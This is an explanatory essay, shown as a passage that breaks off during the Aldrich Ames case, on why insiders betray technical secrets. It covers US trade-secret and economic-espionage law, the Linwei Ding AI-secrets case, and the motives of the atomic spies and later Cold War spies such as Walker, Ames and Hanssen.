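# Why insiders betray technical secrets, from the atomic spies to AI companies

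## What counts as betraying technical secrets, and how motives are known

Betraying technical secrets means passing scientific or engineering knowledge to someone whom its owner has not allowed to have it. Insiders, meaning employees, contractors and others with authorised access, are best placed to do this. Known cases run from the physicists who gave atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union in the 1940s to Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing designs for AI data centres. A common account holds that political belief drove the atomic spies, money drove the Americans who sold secrets to Moscow later in the Cold War, and recruitment by foreign states, above all China, drives today's cases. This account needs testing, because motives may have been mixed all along, or the apparent shift may only reflect a change in the kinds of case the authorities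 count.

### Five kinds of betrayal

US law divides most of what people call spying into separate crimes, mostly according to who receives the secret and what kind of secret it is. Classic espionage is passing national-security information, usually classified, to a foreign government, and prosecutors charge it under statutes that date from 1917. John Walker, a US Navy radioman, did this for the Soviet Union for most of two decades. Economic espionage involves trade secrets, which usually belong to companies, and is meant to benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. A federal judge convicted Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer, of it in 2009 for keeping Space Shuttle documents to benefit China. Trade-secret theft need not involve a foreign state. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, pleaded guilty to it in 2020 for taking a confidential file before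 he left to found a company that Uber later bought.

A leak gives secrets to the press, the public or any other outsider except a foreign intelligence service. In 2013, for example, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, gave classified files to journalists. Whistleblowing is disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger, and the law may protect it if the whistleblower uses the right channel. In 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that the company's staff agreements unlawfully discouraged employees from warning regulators.

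These categories overlap in practice. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the same 1917 statutes they use against spies, without alleging that he had worked for a foreign state. Researchers also group the categories together. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre (PERSEREC), counts leaks, unregistered work as a foreign government's agent, export-control violations and economic espionage alongside classic espionage. *Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017), an article in the CIA's journal, uses "spying" for both espionage and leaking because each is a deliberate abuse of access. Wilder still distinguishes the spy, who delivers in secret, typically to a professional handler who wants the supply to continue, from the leaker, who makes the material public and mostly goes unpaid.

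In whistleblowing, how someone discloses information can matter more than what the information is. Suppose an employee thinks a company's confidential test results reveal a violation of law. Under a provision Congress added to trade-secret law in 2016, the employee is immune from liability for disclosing a trade secret if they show the results in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report the suspected violation. The immunity does not cover posting the same results online.

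### Sections 1831 and 1832

Most of what AI companies want to protect is not classified, so the main criminal statute for them is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Section 1831 covers economic espionage and section 1832 covers trade-secret theft. Both protect information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it. Under both, the defendant must knowingly steal, copy, transmit or receive the secret without authorisation. The differences lie in the other elements, which the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) sets out:

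| Element | Section 1831: economic espionage | Section 1832: trade-secret theft |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Anyone except the owner, including the thief |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intends it, or knows it will follow | Intends it |
| Kind of benefit | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | Not an element | Defendant intends it, or knows it will follow |
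| Link to commerce | Not an element | Secret relates to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce |
| Usual maximum for an individual | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |

Only section 1831 requires a foreign state, and the state must be the beneficiary. A foreign company qualifies only if it is a "foreign instrumentality", meaning that a government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* repeats this statutory definition for trial judges.

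It is less clear whether the state must also take part in the theft. A comment on that model instruction reserves it for cases with evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity". But when Ding argued in 2025 that no government had sponsored his actions, Judge Vince Chhabria answered that the statute contains no such requirement, as Courthouse News reported in *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Chhabria's reading is closer to the statute, whose elements concern what the defendant intended or knew. On that reading, an insider can commit economic espionage without ever dealing with a foreign official.

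Section 1832 has a different gap. Prosecutors cannot use it against someone who takes a secret without intending anyone to gain economically, according to an archived manual page, the U.S. Department of Justice's *1133. 18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*. It might therefore not cover a researcher who published a company's model weights (the numbers an AI model learns in training and runs on) purely out of belief. A prosecutor could still argue that the researcher meant the people who downloaded the file to profit from it. The researcher could also face charges under other criminal statutes or a civil suit. Judging by the wording alone, section 1831 could be more dangerous to the researcher, because it doesn't require economic gain, and knowing that a foreign government will benefit is enough.

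### Motive, intent and the first approach

Motive is why a person acts, and intent is what the person means to bring about. A court must find proof of intent, but not of motive. An engineer who sells a design to a foreign ministry purely to pay off a mortgage has a private motive, but he still has the state of mind that section 1831 requires if he knows that the ministry will benefit. Similarly, affection for a country does not prove an intent to help its government.

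Ding's case depended on this difference. Prosecutors alleged that he began uploading Google files to a personal account in May 2022, discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up around June, and later founded an AI company in China. In his 2025 ruling, Chhabria thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself, and warned that benefiting China as a country would not be enough. But he let the charges stand because a company memo described marketing to public universities and municipal governments.

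The jury then convicted Ding on seven counts under each section. The uploads had ended by spring 2023, but the evidence of plans to work with state bodies dated from that September and later. Chhabria doubted that the later plans could show what Ding intended at the time of the theft. Courthouse News covered that hearing in *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. In August 2026 he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. The evidence suggested at most that by late 2023 Ding had formed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and Ding received a sentence of just under a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Neither the jury's verdict nor the acquittal established whether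 Ding felt loyalty to China.

A volunteer offers secrets without being approached, while a recruited agent begins after an approach by an intelligence service, a friend or a relative. Herbig classes 60% of the Americans who began spying since 1990 as volunteers, and finds that family or friends, rather than a foreign service, brought in two-fifths of the recruits. Walker volunteered by walking into the Soviet embassy in Washington. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman with a handler in China, recruited Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, by befriending him, paying for trips to Las Vegas and holding out the prospect of a consulting job. Bergersen believed Kuo's claim that the information was going to Taiwan, so his loyalties cannot be inferred from where the documents actually went.

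The distinction between volunteers and recruits matters for understanding motive because a volunteer must have had some reason to act before any contact, whereas a recruiter can strengthen a weak motive or create one. Wilder describes intelligence services that increase a target's gambling debts, or draw the target into a risky affair, to make recruitment more likely.

Intelligence officers often sort motives using the mnemonic MICE. Money covers pay and relief from debt. Ideology is a political or moral belief that the recipient ought to have the secret. Compromise, which some versions call coercion, is pressure such as blackmail or a threat to relatives. Ego includes pride, the wish for recognition or excitement, and resentment at an employer who failed to see the insider's worth.

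US espionage studies classify motives differently. Herbig uses "divided loyalties" for an American's commitment to another country or cause above the United States, and she includes Communism. A Communist and a nationalist can therefore fall into the same category in her figures, but anyone testing the three-stage account needs to distinguish them.

### How motives become known

Confessions are the fullest source of evidence about motive, but also the most open to self-interest. Herbig writes that spies who have been found out tend to see their past intentions in a "changed and often generous light". She prefers evidence from the time of the crime, but concedes that for some people only the later account exists. Prosecutors often accept a lesser charge in return for information, and a defendant who wants leniency has reason to sound candid and sorry. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the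 Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, seems to have confessed in January 1950 in the hope of keeping his post at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory. Self-respect also gives spies a reason to say they acted on principle rather than for money. A claim of conviction may still be true, but it needs support from evidence that predates the arrest.

Such support exists for the atomic spies. Venona, a US codebreaking project begun in 1943, recovered all or part of roughly 3,000 Soviet cables, most of them from the 1940s. The US government began to publish them in 1995. The officers who wrote the cables did not expect Americans to read them, and their agents had not yet been caught and had no need to make excuses. A November 1944 cable from New York describes Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, as "politically developed". This is good evidence that Soviet intelligence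 considered Hall a believer, but weaker evidence of what Hall himself thought, because the judgement came second-hand from a contact who had met him, and an officer reporting to Moscow had something to gain from presenting a source as committed. Many of the cables are also fragments, and analysts had to work out whom each cover name referred to.

The Vassiliev notebooks give more detail from KGB files. Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer turned journalist, copied and summarised records in Moscow in the mid-1990s for a book project, filling more than 1,100 pages. His notes can cover an agent's work over years, including what the agent asked for and whether he took money. But Russian officials chose which files Vassiliev saw, he chose what to write down, and outside historians cannot check his notes against the originals. A match between a notebook entry and a Venona cable suggests that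 Vassiliev copied accurately, but both may come from the same Soviet officer's report, so the match does not show that the officer judged the agent correctly.

Court records contain sworn testimony and documents from the time, but the parties select this evidence to prove or disprove the elements of an offence, and they raise motive when it helps their case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* cites Ding's application to a Shanghai talent program, a state scheme that offers researchers abroad pay, funding or posts to bring their knowledge to China. Ding wrote that his company's product would help raise China's computing infrastructure to the international level. He may have written this out of patriotism, but anyone applying for that government's support would have had reason to write the same. When a defendant pleads guilty, the record is usually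 thinner because no witnesses are cross-examined.

Interviewers can ask about things a trial leaves out, and from the 1980s US intelligence agencies questioned imprisoned spies in a study called Project Slammer. Such interviews include only spies who were caught and jailed and are willing to talk, sometimes years later, when they have already settled on their version of events. Researchers can also mistake a trait these spies share for a cause of their spying. Wilder reports that psychologists who study spies consistently find psychopathy, narcissism, immaturity and grandiosity, but she acknowledges that a great many people with some of these traits never do anything wrong.

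### The rival explanations

Competing explanations of why insiders betray secrets rely on different evidence. One explanation is that some insiders act from conviction. They believe the recipient ought to have the secret and would hand it over unpaid. The best evidence for this is volunteers who turned down money. Those who stress money and pride look for debts and grievances that predate the first contact, and they are suspicious of talk of principle. The case for state recruitment depends on timing, since an offer of pay, a laboratory or a company can explain a betrayal only if it reached the insider before they decided to take the secret.

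The remaining view is that motive labels explain little, because motives are mixed and most people who have them betray nothing. Wilder leans toward this view. She argues that someone spies only when a vulnerable personality, a personal crisis and an opportunity come together, which makes greed or belief at most one part of the cause. However, her article covers only self-serving spies and excludes those she calls heroic, who are the main evidence for conviction as a motive.

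## Conviction as the main motive among the atomic spies

The best evidence that conviction can lead an insider to betray secrets comes from the people who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1940s. Most of them had Communist ties before they had access to any secrets, and two of the physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, went looking for a Soviet contact themselves.

Some argue that belief produces the most damaging technical spies because a senior scientist with a good post and absorbing work usually can't be bought. A believer in the same post may volunteer, which spares the foreign service the risk of approaching a stranger. He asks for little or no money, so investigators have no unexplained income to notice. He also understands the work well enough to pick out what matters.

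Fuchs fits this description better than anyone. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by staff of the US Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, calls it "hardly an exaggeration" to say that he had done more damage than any other spy in history. It argues that large-scale atomic spying required a trained specialist with critical access who was willing to sacrifice his own country. About 200,000 people worked on the wartime project in the United States, Britain and Canada, but only a few hundred knew enough to give Moscow sweeping information. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, each thought that Fuchs alone might have saved the Soviets about a year.

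Belief explains only part of the damage Fuchs did. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, had also been a young Communist. When a Soviet official asked him for a formula describing the bomb's explosive lenses, he couldn't supply it, and the committee's staff thought Fuchs probably did so later. Both men were willing to spy, but Fuchs's training and position made him more useful to the Soviets.

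### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs's family had suffered greatly for its politics before he handled any secret. His father, a Lutheran pastor who became a Quaker, spoke publicly for socialism and spent nine months in a Nazi concentration camp. Fuchs joined the Social Democrats as a student, then went over to the Communists in the early 1930s. The writer Rebecca West, whom the committee quotes at length, attributed the change to disgust that the Social Democrats could not fight the Nazis. In February 1933, on a train to Berlin, he read that the Reichstag had burned, took the hammer and sickle badge out of his coat and went into hiding. The party told him to finish his studies abroad, because a Soviet Germany would need members with technical training. He reached Britain that year and took doctorates at Bristol and Edinburgh.

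In 1940 Britain interned Fuchs as an enemy alien and shipped him to Canada. Kurt Singer, another writer in the committee's collection, believed that internment revived his waning Communism and gave him a grievance against Britain. West thought he had no grounds for one, since British institutions had educated and supported him, and a tribunal had earlier accepted his party membership as proof that he opposed Hitler. Resentment may have played some part, but in the portion of his confession that the prosecution read in court, Fuchs mentioned his release only to establish when the next events took place.

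After Klaus Fuchs was released in 1941, Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, asked him to help with war work in Birmingham. The work turned out to be research on the bomb. "I decided to inform Russia," Fuchs later said of the moment he learned its purpose. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, the British security service's history of the case, he offered to help the Soviets late that year, after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union. He went to Jürgen Kuczynski, an exiled German Communist, who put him in touch with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. The National Archives catalogue dates the offer to 1942 but also describes Fuchs as a volunteer.

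Fuchs volunteered, but he had unusually good connections. A physicist with the same opinions and no party comrades would have had to approach an embassy and risk being seen, while Fuchs only had to ask someone he already trusted. His next contact, Ursula Beurton, was also a German Communist. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* reproduces a passage in which she remembers their short meetings as precious because both of them were so isolated. Fuchs had got his beliefs from the party, and through it he also found company and a safe way to act on them.

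Fuchs gave the Russians more information over time. In the part of his confession transcribed in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he had at first meant only to tell them that work on the bomb was going on. They wanted details, and he agreed to supply them, beginning mainly with his own results. He moved with the project to New York in December 1943 and to Los Alamos in August 1944. At Los Alamos he gave away the principle of the plutonium bomb's design, which he considered the worst thing he had done. He said that during this period he had complete confidence in Soviet policy and believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to death.

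Fuchs's colleagues noticed nothing. Hans Bethe, who headed his division at Los Alamos, said that if Fuchs was a spy "he played his role absolutely perfectly." Fuchs explained how he did it in the confession he dictated in January 1950. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015), an essay by a historian of nuclear secrecy, prints a fuller version of the passage than the court heard. Fuchs said he had used his Marxist philosophy to divide his mind into two compartments. In one he made friends, helped people and behaved as the man he wanted to be. The other held the spy, whom he could forget about while trusting him to step in if a conversation came near danger. Looking back, he called this "a controlled schizophrenia", meaning a deliberate separation of loyalties rather than an illness. The phrase has become the best-known line of the confession. It explains how he managed to deceive people he liked, but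 gives little insight into why he chose to.

After the war Fuchs began to disapprove of much that the Soviet Union did, though he still expected it to build a new world. At Harwell he started to "sift" what he passed on. He missed one meeting because he was ill, then decided not to go to the next. He made his last delivery in February or March 1949, months before MI5 confronted him that December. If this sequence is accurate, it is strong evidence for conviction, because he passed on less as his belief weakened, and losing that belief would not have given a man spying for pay a reason to stop. But the sequence comes from Fuchs himself, at a time when he wanted to appear to have already turned back.

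The evidence for Fuchs's communist belief is stronger than the evidence for his repentance. He had risked his safety as a Communist in Germany years before he had any secrets to sell, and British officials held a Gestapo report, which they could not verify, that named him as a Communist. The money he took from the Soviets was mostly small sums for expenses. Dick White, a later head of MI5, thought his motives "relatively speaking pure" compared with those of spies who wanted cash. The prosecutor, Sir Hartley Shawcross, told the court that Fuchs's communism was "at once the explanation" and the tragedy of the case, according to *FUCHS PLEADS GUILTY*, a newspaper report of the trial. Shawcross may have welcomed a chance to warn the public about communism, but he had no reason to avoid accusing Fuchs of greed.

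### Hall's argument against an American monopoly

Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and became the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* recounts that he had watched his family struggle through the Great Depression and joined a Marxist club at Harvard. In October 1944, aged 19 and on leave in New York, he offered information to the Soviets. The Nuclear Museum's *Espionage* (2014) says he went to the American Communist Party's office, while *Spies*, an older history from the Los Alamos laboratory, says he walked into a Soviet embassy in New York, but both agree that he made the first move. Late that year Saville Sax, his former Harvard roommate, carried a description of implosion to a Soviet officer. Implosion sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with conventional explosives.

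Hall explained himself in public only in 1997, in written statements to the journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel. He wrote that in 1944 he had worried about an American monopoly of atomic weapons "if there should be a postwar depression". To help prevent it he had contemplated "a brief encounter with a Soviet agent", just to tell the Soviets that the project existed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944* reported. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

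1. The United States was likely to finish the war as the only country with atomic weapons.
2. A depression might follow the war.
3. A United States in depression, with no rival able to answer its bomb, would be dangerous.
4. The danger would be smaller if the Soviet Union could build a bomb too.
5. The American and British governments were not going to tell the Soviets.
6. Therefore someone who knew about the project should tell them.

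Hall said he feared an American monopoly on atomic weapons, and he linked that fear to a possible depression. His conclusion that he should pass secrets to the Soviets follows only if a Soviet bomb would make the world safer and nobody in authority would speak to Moscow, but he stated neither assumption, at least in these remarks.

Hall had good grounds for expecting a monopoly. He could see the scale of the work, and that British scientists were taking part but Soviet ones were not. No one had yet tested a bomb, and the Allies still feared a German one, but by October 1944 Allied troops had reached Germany's border and he could reasonably expect Hitler to lose before Germany could build one. He also had reason to fear a depression. Many economists expected mass unemployment once war orders stopped, and Hall had grown up in the last slump. He could not have foreseen the long boom that followed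 instead.

There was less reason to suppose that hard times would make the United States a menace, because the historical evidence available in 1944 was mixed. The Depression had helped bring Hitler to power in Germany, and a young Marxist would naturally have had that example in mind. But in the United States it had led to Franklin Roosevelt's election and a decade of reluctance to fight abroad.

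Hall's argument depends on the claim that a Soviet bomb would reduce the danger, which is also the hardest part to defend given what he could have known. Wellerstein (2014), in *The riddle of Julius Rosenberg*, calls the idea "the essence of deterrence theory" and declines to dismiss it as naive. But strategists had not worked out that theory in 1944, and it requires more than a second country with a bomb. Each side must be able to strike back after an attack, and each must have leaders who prefer keeping the peace to risking a first strike. Newspaper readers in 1944 knew about the Moscow show trials, Stalin's pact with Hitler and the Soviet attack on Finland. They also knew that Soviet soldiers were doing most of the fighting against Germany, which evidently mattered more to Hall. Decades later, he conceded that he had been mistaken about the nature of the Soviet state.

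Hall was right that the governments meant to keep silent, though he couldn't have known how firmly. That same year Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who advised at Los Alamos under the name Baker, urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the bomb before it was finished, hoping to avoid an arms race. They refused. Bohr shared Hall's worry about what secrecy would do after the war, and took it to the people entitled to decide. Hall, at 19, had no such access, but neither did most of the scientists around him. Bethe remembered colleagues at Los Alamos talking about the international exchange of scientific information, and Hall wrote of the monopoly, "I was not the only scientist to take that view." Very few scientists who held this view went to the Soviets, so the belief alone was not enough to make someone a spy.

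Hall's actions also didn't match his argument. He said he had in mind only a brief encounter to reveal the project's existence, but he also described how the bomb worked. According to the Nuclear Museum, he was still passing information, by then about the hydrogen bomb, when he moved to Chicago after the war. The brief encounter would have changed nothing, though Hall didn't know this, because John Cairncross, a British civil servant, had told Moscow about the bomb research in 1941, and Fuchs had followed. Ending a monopoly might require design details, in which case the contact Hall described could not have achieved his purpose.

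Wellerstein is somewhat skeptical of Hall's explanation. He points out that a balance of power was easier to invoke in 1997 than in 1944, and suspects that Hall acted partly out of a clever teenager's certainty that he knew best. The suspicion is fair, but Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who also spied on the atomic project, made a similar argument in early 1946, when he told police that he had wanted to make sure atomic energy was "not confined to U. S. A." His statement shows that people in Hall's position were already reasoning this way before the nuclear standoff made the idea familiar, though it can't show what Hall himself was thinking.

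### Who made the first approach

Fuchs and Hall are the natural examples for anyone arguing that believers volunteer. Across a wider group of atomic spies the pattern is less tidy:

| Insider | First approach | Payment | Party and family ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Volunteered through a German Communist, 1941 or 1942 | Small sums, mostly for expenses | German Communist Party member |
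| Theodore Hall | Volunteered, October 1944 | None known | Marxist student club; former roommate as courier |
| Allan Nunn May | Soviet officer called on him in Montreal, about 1945 | $500 to $700 and some whisky | Secret Communist |
| Julius Rosenberg | Unclear; spying by 1942 | Unclear | Party member from 1939; recruited his wife's brother |
| David Greenglass | His wife and brother-in-law, November 1944 | $850, then $5,000 to flee | Young Communist League |
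| George Koval | Soviet military intelligence, while he lived in the Soviet Union | Unclear | Family had moved to the Soviet Union |
| Oscar Seborer | Unknown | Unknown | Brothers in the same Soviet network |

Nunn May was an ardent Communist, but he did not volunteer as a spy. Soviet officers in Ottawa already knew about his politics and his importance as a scientist when one of them, Lieutenant Angelov, went to his apartment on Moscow's instructions to recruit him. His politics still mattered because they helped make him worth approaching. He gave Angelov tiny samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233 and a written report on atomic research. In his signed statement he called this "a contribution I could make to the safety of mankind" and said he had accepted money against his will. The judge said he could not understand how a man in Nunn May's position had the "crass conceit" to decide such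 a matter alone, and added that Nunn May had been paid, whether or not money was his object.

The joint committee's staff described small cash payments as a standard Soviet technique for compromising agents. Taking the money marked an agent's submission and gave the handlers something to blackmail them with later. If that is right, a recorded payment is weak evidence of greed, and the practice suggests that Soviet officers did not rely entirely on belief to keep an agent working.

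Rosenberg's motive is the hardest to establish because he never admitted anything. He was an engineer who worked for the US Army Signal Corps, and he gave the Soviets military electronics, including a model of a proximity fuse, a device that sets off a shell when it comes near its target. His part in atomic spying was to recruit others. One was Russell McNutt, a friend at the company designing a uranium plant in Tennessee, who supplied plans but turned down a move to the plant despite Soviet pleas. Wellerstein believes that a confession would have saved both Rosenberg and his wife from execution in 1953, and finds his silence baffling. Refusing to talk when facing execution looks like conviction, but it could equally have been loyalty to the friends he would have had to name.

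Greenglass fits the argument less well. He learned that he was working on an atomic bomb only in November 1944, when his wife Ruth told him what she had heard from Rosenberg, his sister Ethel's husband. Rosenberg's side had chosen him because of his Communist past, so belief was one reason for the approach, but the request reached him through his wife and came from a brother-in-law he had known since his teens. He took $850 in all, willingly according to the committee, and the staff thought that for him money "may have been a distinct factor". How far his relatives led him is uncertain, because he described their role in testimony that kept Ruth out of prison, and he later admitted lying about his sister. An intercepted Soviet cable from 1944 mentions Ruth's recruitment, which independently supports that part of his story.

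Koval hardly counts as an insider who changed sides, because he joined the GRU years before he had access to any secrets. He was born in Iowa, and his family moved to the Soviet Union in 1932, during the Depression. The GRU recruited him there, trained him and sent him back to the United States. In 1944 the US Army drafted him and assigned him to Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, as a health physics officer with top-secret clearance. He may have joined the GRU out of belief, for a career, or because his family now lived under Soviet rule.

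The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr identified Seborer as a Soviet spy only in 2019. He was an electrical engineer at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and worked on the wiring of the bomb's explosive trigger. That could have made him valuable to the Soviets, but nobody has established what he gave them. He later settled in Russia and died there in 2015, which is consistent with spying out of conviction but doesn't prove it.

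Of these seven, only Fuchs and Hall clearly volunteered, and only Fuchs and Nunn May held senior scientific posts. The evidence better supports the claim about pay. No one in the group is known to have grown rich, and the spy who took money most readily supplied the information that the committee's staff rated least useful.

### Four beliefs under one label

Calling all of these motives "ideology" hides the differences between them. Haynes distinguishes spies enamoured of communism from those who wanted nuclear parity so that no country would hold a monopoly. Loyalty to a wartime ally and hatred of fascism also appear in the cases, and these four motives would lead to different behaviour. A spy who fears a monopoly has no reason to hand over anything except atomic secrets, and one who wants to help an ally should stop when the war ends.

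By that test, party loyalty explains more than the spies' own justifications do. Rosenberg passed on the proximity fuse, and Nunn May passed on the little he knew about American anti-aircraft shells, though neither had any bearing on an atomic monopoly. Someone who answers whatever question the handler asks is behaving more like a supporter of the Soviet Union than like a scientist worried about one weapon.

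The alliance clearly mattered to Fuchs. He made his offer after Germany attacked the Soviet Union, and White described him as a scientist angry that the Western Allies were withholding vital information from a wartime partner. But he went on spying for almost four years after Germany surrendered, when there was no longer a common enemy. He also hated fascism, and History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* credits Soviet support for the Spanish republic in the 1930s with settling his allegiance. That hatred seems to have mattered mainly because it made him a Communist, after which he no longer needed the fight against Hitler as a reason to spy.

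Fear of a monopoly fits Nunn May's decision to stop spying better than his decision to start. Before he left Canada, Soviet officers had arranged for him to meet a new contact outside the British Museum in London, but he never went. He told police that secret dealings were no longer appropriate, because governments had begun to publish information and international control of atomic energy looked possible. He was under investigation and had a strong motive to say this even if it was untrue. If he was telling the truth, his willingness to spy depended on the political situation, and a change in policy ended it when surveillance had not.

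Spies who held these beliefs could also be vain. The committee's staff speculated that they were shy, solitary men who relished secretly knowing that they were affecting the destiny of nations. But the staff conceded that Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist they counted among the betrayers after he fled to the Soviet Union, was sociable and liked telling jokes. Harry Gold, the courier who collected papers from Fuchs and Greenglass, is a firmer example. Wellerstein describes him as only mildly political and uninterested in money, but desperate for approval. His handlers kept him working for years by encouraging him. After his arrest he wanted the FBI agents to like him too, and told them everything.

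### Why the supply of believers shrank

Communists had entered the wartime project easily. The Army, which handled clearances, was watching for German, Italian and Japanese agents as well as Soviet ones, and had to hire tens of thousands of people quickly. It accepted Britain's assurances about Fuchs and Nunn May without asking what they were based on. The FBI took over investigations of atomic workers in 1947, and by then a Communist past could end a career. The Signal Corps had already dismissed Rosenberg in early 1945 after learning of his party membership.

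Defectors did as much as screening to break up the wartime spy networks. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, walked out in September 1945 with papers that led investigators to Nunn May. According to the Moynihan Commission, a later US inquiry into government secrecy, Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier for the Soviets, told the FBI about her work that November. Investigators could trace one spy from another through the same party networks that believers had used to find a handler through friends. In 1951 the joint committee's staff knew of no successful atomic espionage against the United States since mid-1946. They were too confident, since they knew nothing of Hall, but the wartime networks had largely gone.

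Mass disillusion with communism came later. The committee's staff still counted several tens of thousands of American Communists in 1951. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes and Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary, and by the end of the decade the party was down to a few thousand members. These events help explain why so few new believers replaced the old ones. They came too late to explain why the atomic networks collapsed in the late 1940s, although Fuchs's private doubts show that some spies had become disillusioned earlier.

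Some of the spies' reasons also no longer applied. Germany had lost, the wartime alliance had broken up, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, so there was no American monopoly left to prevent. Attachment to the Soviet Union itself remained, and in a few people it endured. Melita Norwood, a secretary to a director of Britain's wartime atomic project, kept supplying Soviet intelligence into the 1970s. When her spying became public in the 1990s, she said she would do it again.

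## Money and pride as the main motives among later Cold War spies

Most Americans who spied in the 1970s and 1980s did it for money rather than out of belief. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, classified the motives of 139 Americans charged with spying during or just after the Cold War. They judged money the primary motive in 55.4% of cases and ideology in 23.7%. They counted only six people who had begun spying for ideological reasons since 1980, and their causes included support for white-ruled South Africa and peace between Peru and Ecuador.

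One reason to call these betrayals sales is how the spies behaved. They tended to name a price early, and some chose a buyer for what it would pay, whereas an American Communist spying in 1944 had only the Soviet Union in mind. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold first to Soviet military intelligence (the GRU) and later moved to the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, partly because he thought it paid more.

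Spies' statements after their arrests also suggest that money was a main motive. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the aircraft maker Northrop, was in serious financial trouble when he offered documents on "quiet" radar to a man he took for a KGB officer, asking for $25,000. The buyer was an undercover FBI agent, and a court sentenced Cavanagh to life in prison in 1985. Cavanagh explained that he "didn't have the foggiest idea of how to rob a bank." This admission is easier to believe than a claim of principle because it is so unflattering.

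Many people with access to classified information need money, but Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 of all those with access ever betray it. Financial need therefore can't be the whole explanation, and those who see the later spies as sellers of secrets usually add pride. On this view, someone who thinks his employer has overlooked him finds it easier to take payment from a foreign service that treats him as important.

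### Walker, Ames and Hanssen

In 1985 the US authorities arrested eleven Americans for espionage, a record year according to Herbig's study. One of them was John Walker, the former Navy radioman. That April Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, approached the KGB for the first time, and in October Hanssen went back to spying after a break of four years. All three men volunteered:

| | John Walker, US Navy | Aldrich Ames, CIA | Robert Hanssen, FBI |
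|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Debts from a failing bar | Divorce, debts and plans for a new family | No single event at first; heavy debts by 1999 |
| First contact | Walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, 1967 | Left a letter at the same embassy, April 1985 | Took a package to a GRU officer in New York, November 1979 |
| What he sold | Settings for naval cipher machines | Names of Soviet sources working for the CIA and FBI | Names of sources, nuclear war plans, weapons technology |
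| Sums | About $1 million | About $2.5 million | At least $571,000 and three diamonds |
| His own explanation | Money; later, contempt for the Cold War | Financial pressure, then a sense that he could not go back | An "addiction" to espionage; debts in 1999 |
| Sentence | Life | Life | Life |

Walker's is the clearest case of spying for money. In 1967 he was a warrant officer in Norfolk, Virginia, handling messages to submarines, and a bar he had bought in South Carolina was losing money. He took a cipher key list to the Soviet embassy. Key lists gave the settings for the Navy's cipher machines, so a foreign service with both the list and a machine could read the messages. The Soviets paid him a regular salary.

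Walker lost his access to secrets when he retired from the Navy in 1976, but he kept supplying them through Jerry Whitworth, a Navy friend who earned about $332,000. Later he brought in his brother Arthur and his son Michael, a young sailor. Michael received only about $1,000 and seems mainly to have wanted to please his father, so even this ring, which Walker ran much like a business, did not depend on money alone. Years after his arrest Walker dismissed the Cold War as a farce, and he may have meant it, but he had gone to the embassy to negotiate a price.

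Ames feared his debts more than their size warranted. When he separated from his first wife in 1983, he agreed to pay her $12,600 over three and a half years and to take on $33,350 of credit card and other debts, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). He believed the settlement might bankrupt him. Rosario Casas, a former Colombian diplomat, had moved in with him, and they wanted children and a house. After his conviction he told Senator Dennis DeConcini, the committee's chairman, that he had been "clearly overreacting" and could have worked his way out of the debt.

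Ames planned to cheat the KGB by selling it the names of its own men. In the letter he named two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA but who the CIA believed were under KGB control. He asked for $50,000 and identified himself by including a page from an internal CIA directory. On May 17 a Soviet diplomat gave him the cash over lunch. Ames said he had meant to stop there.

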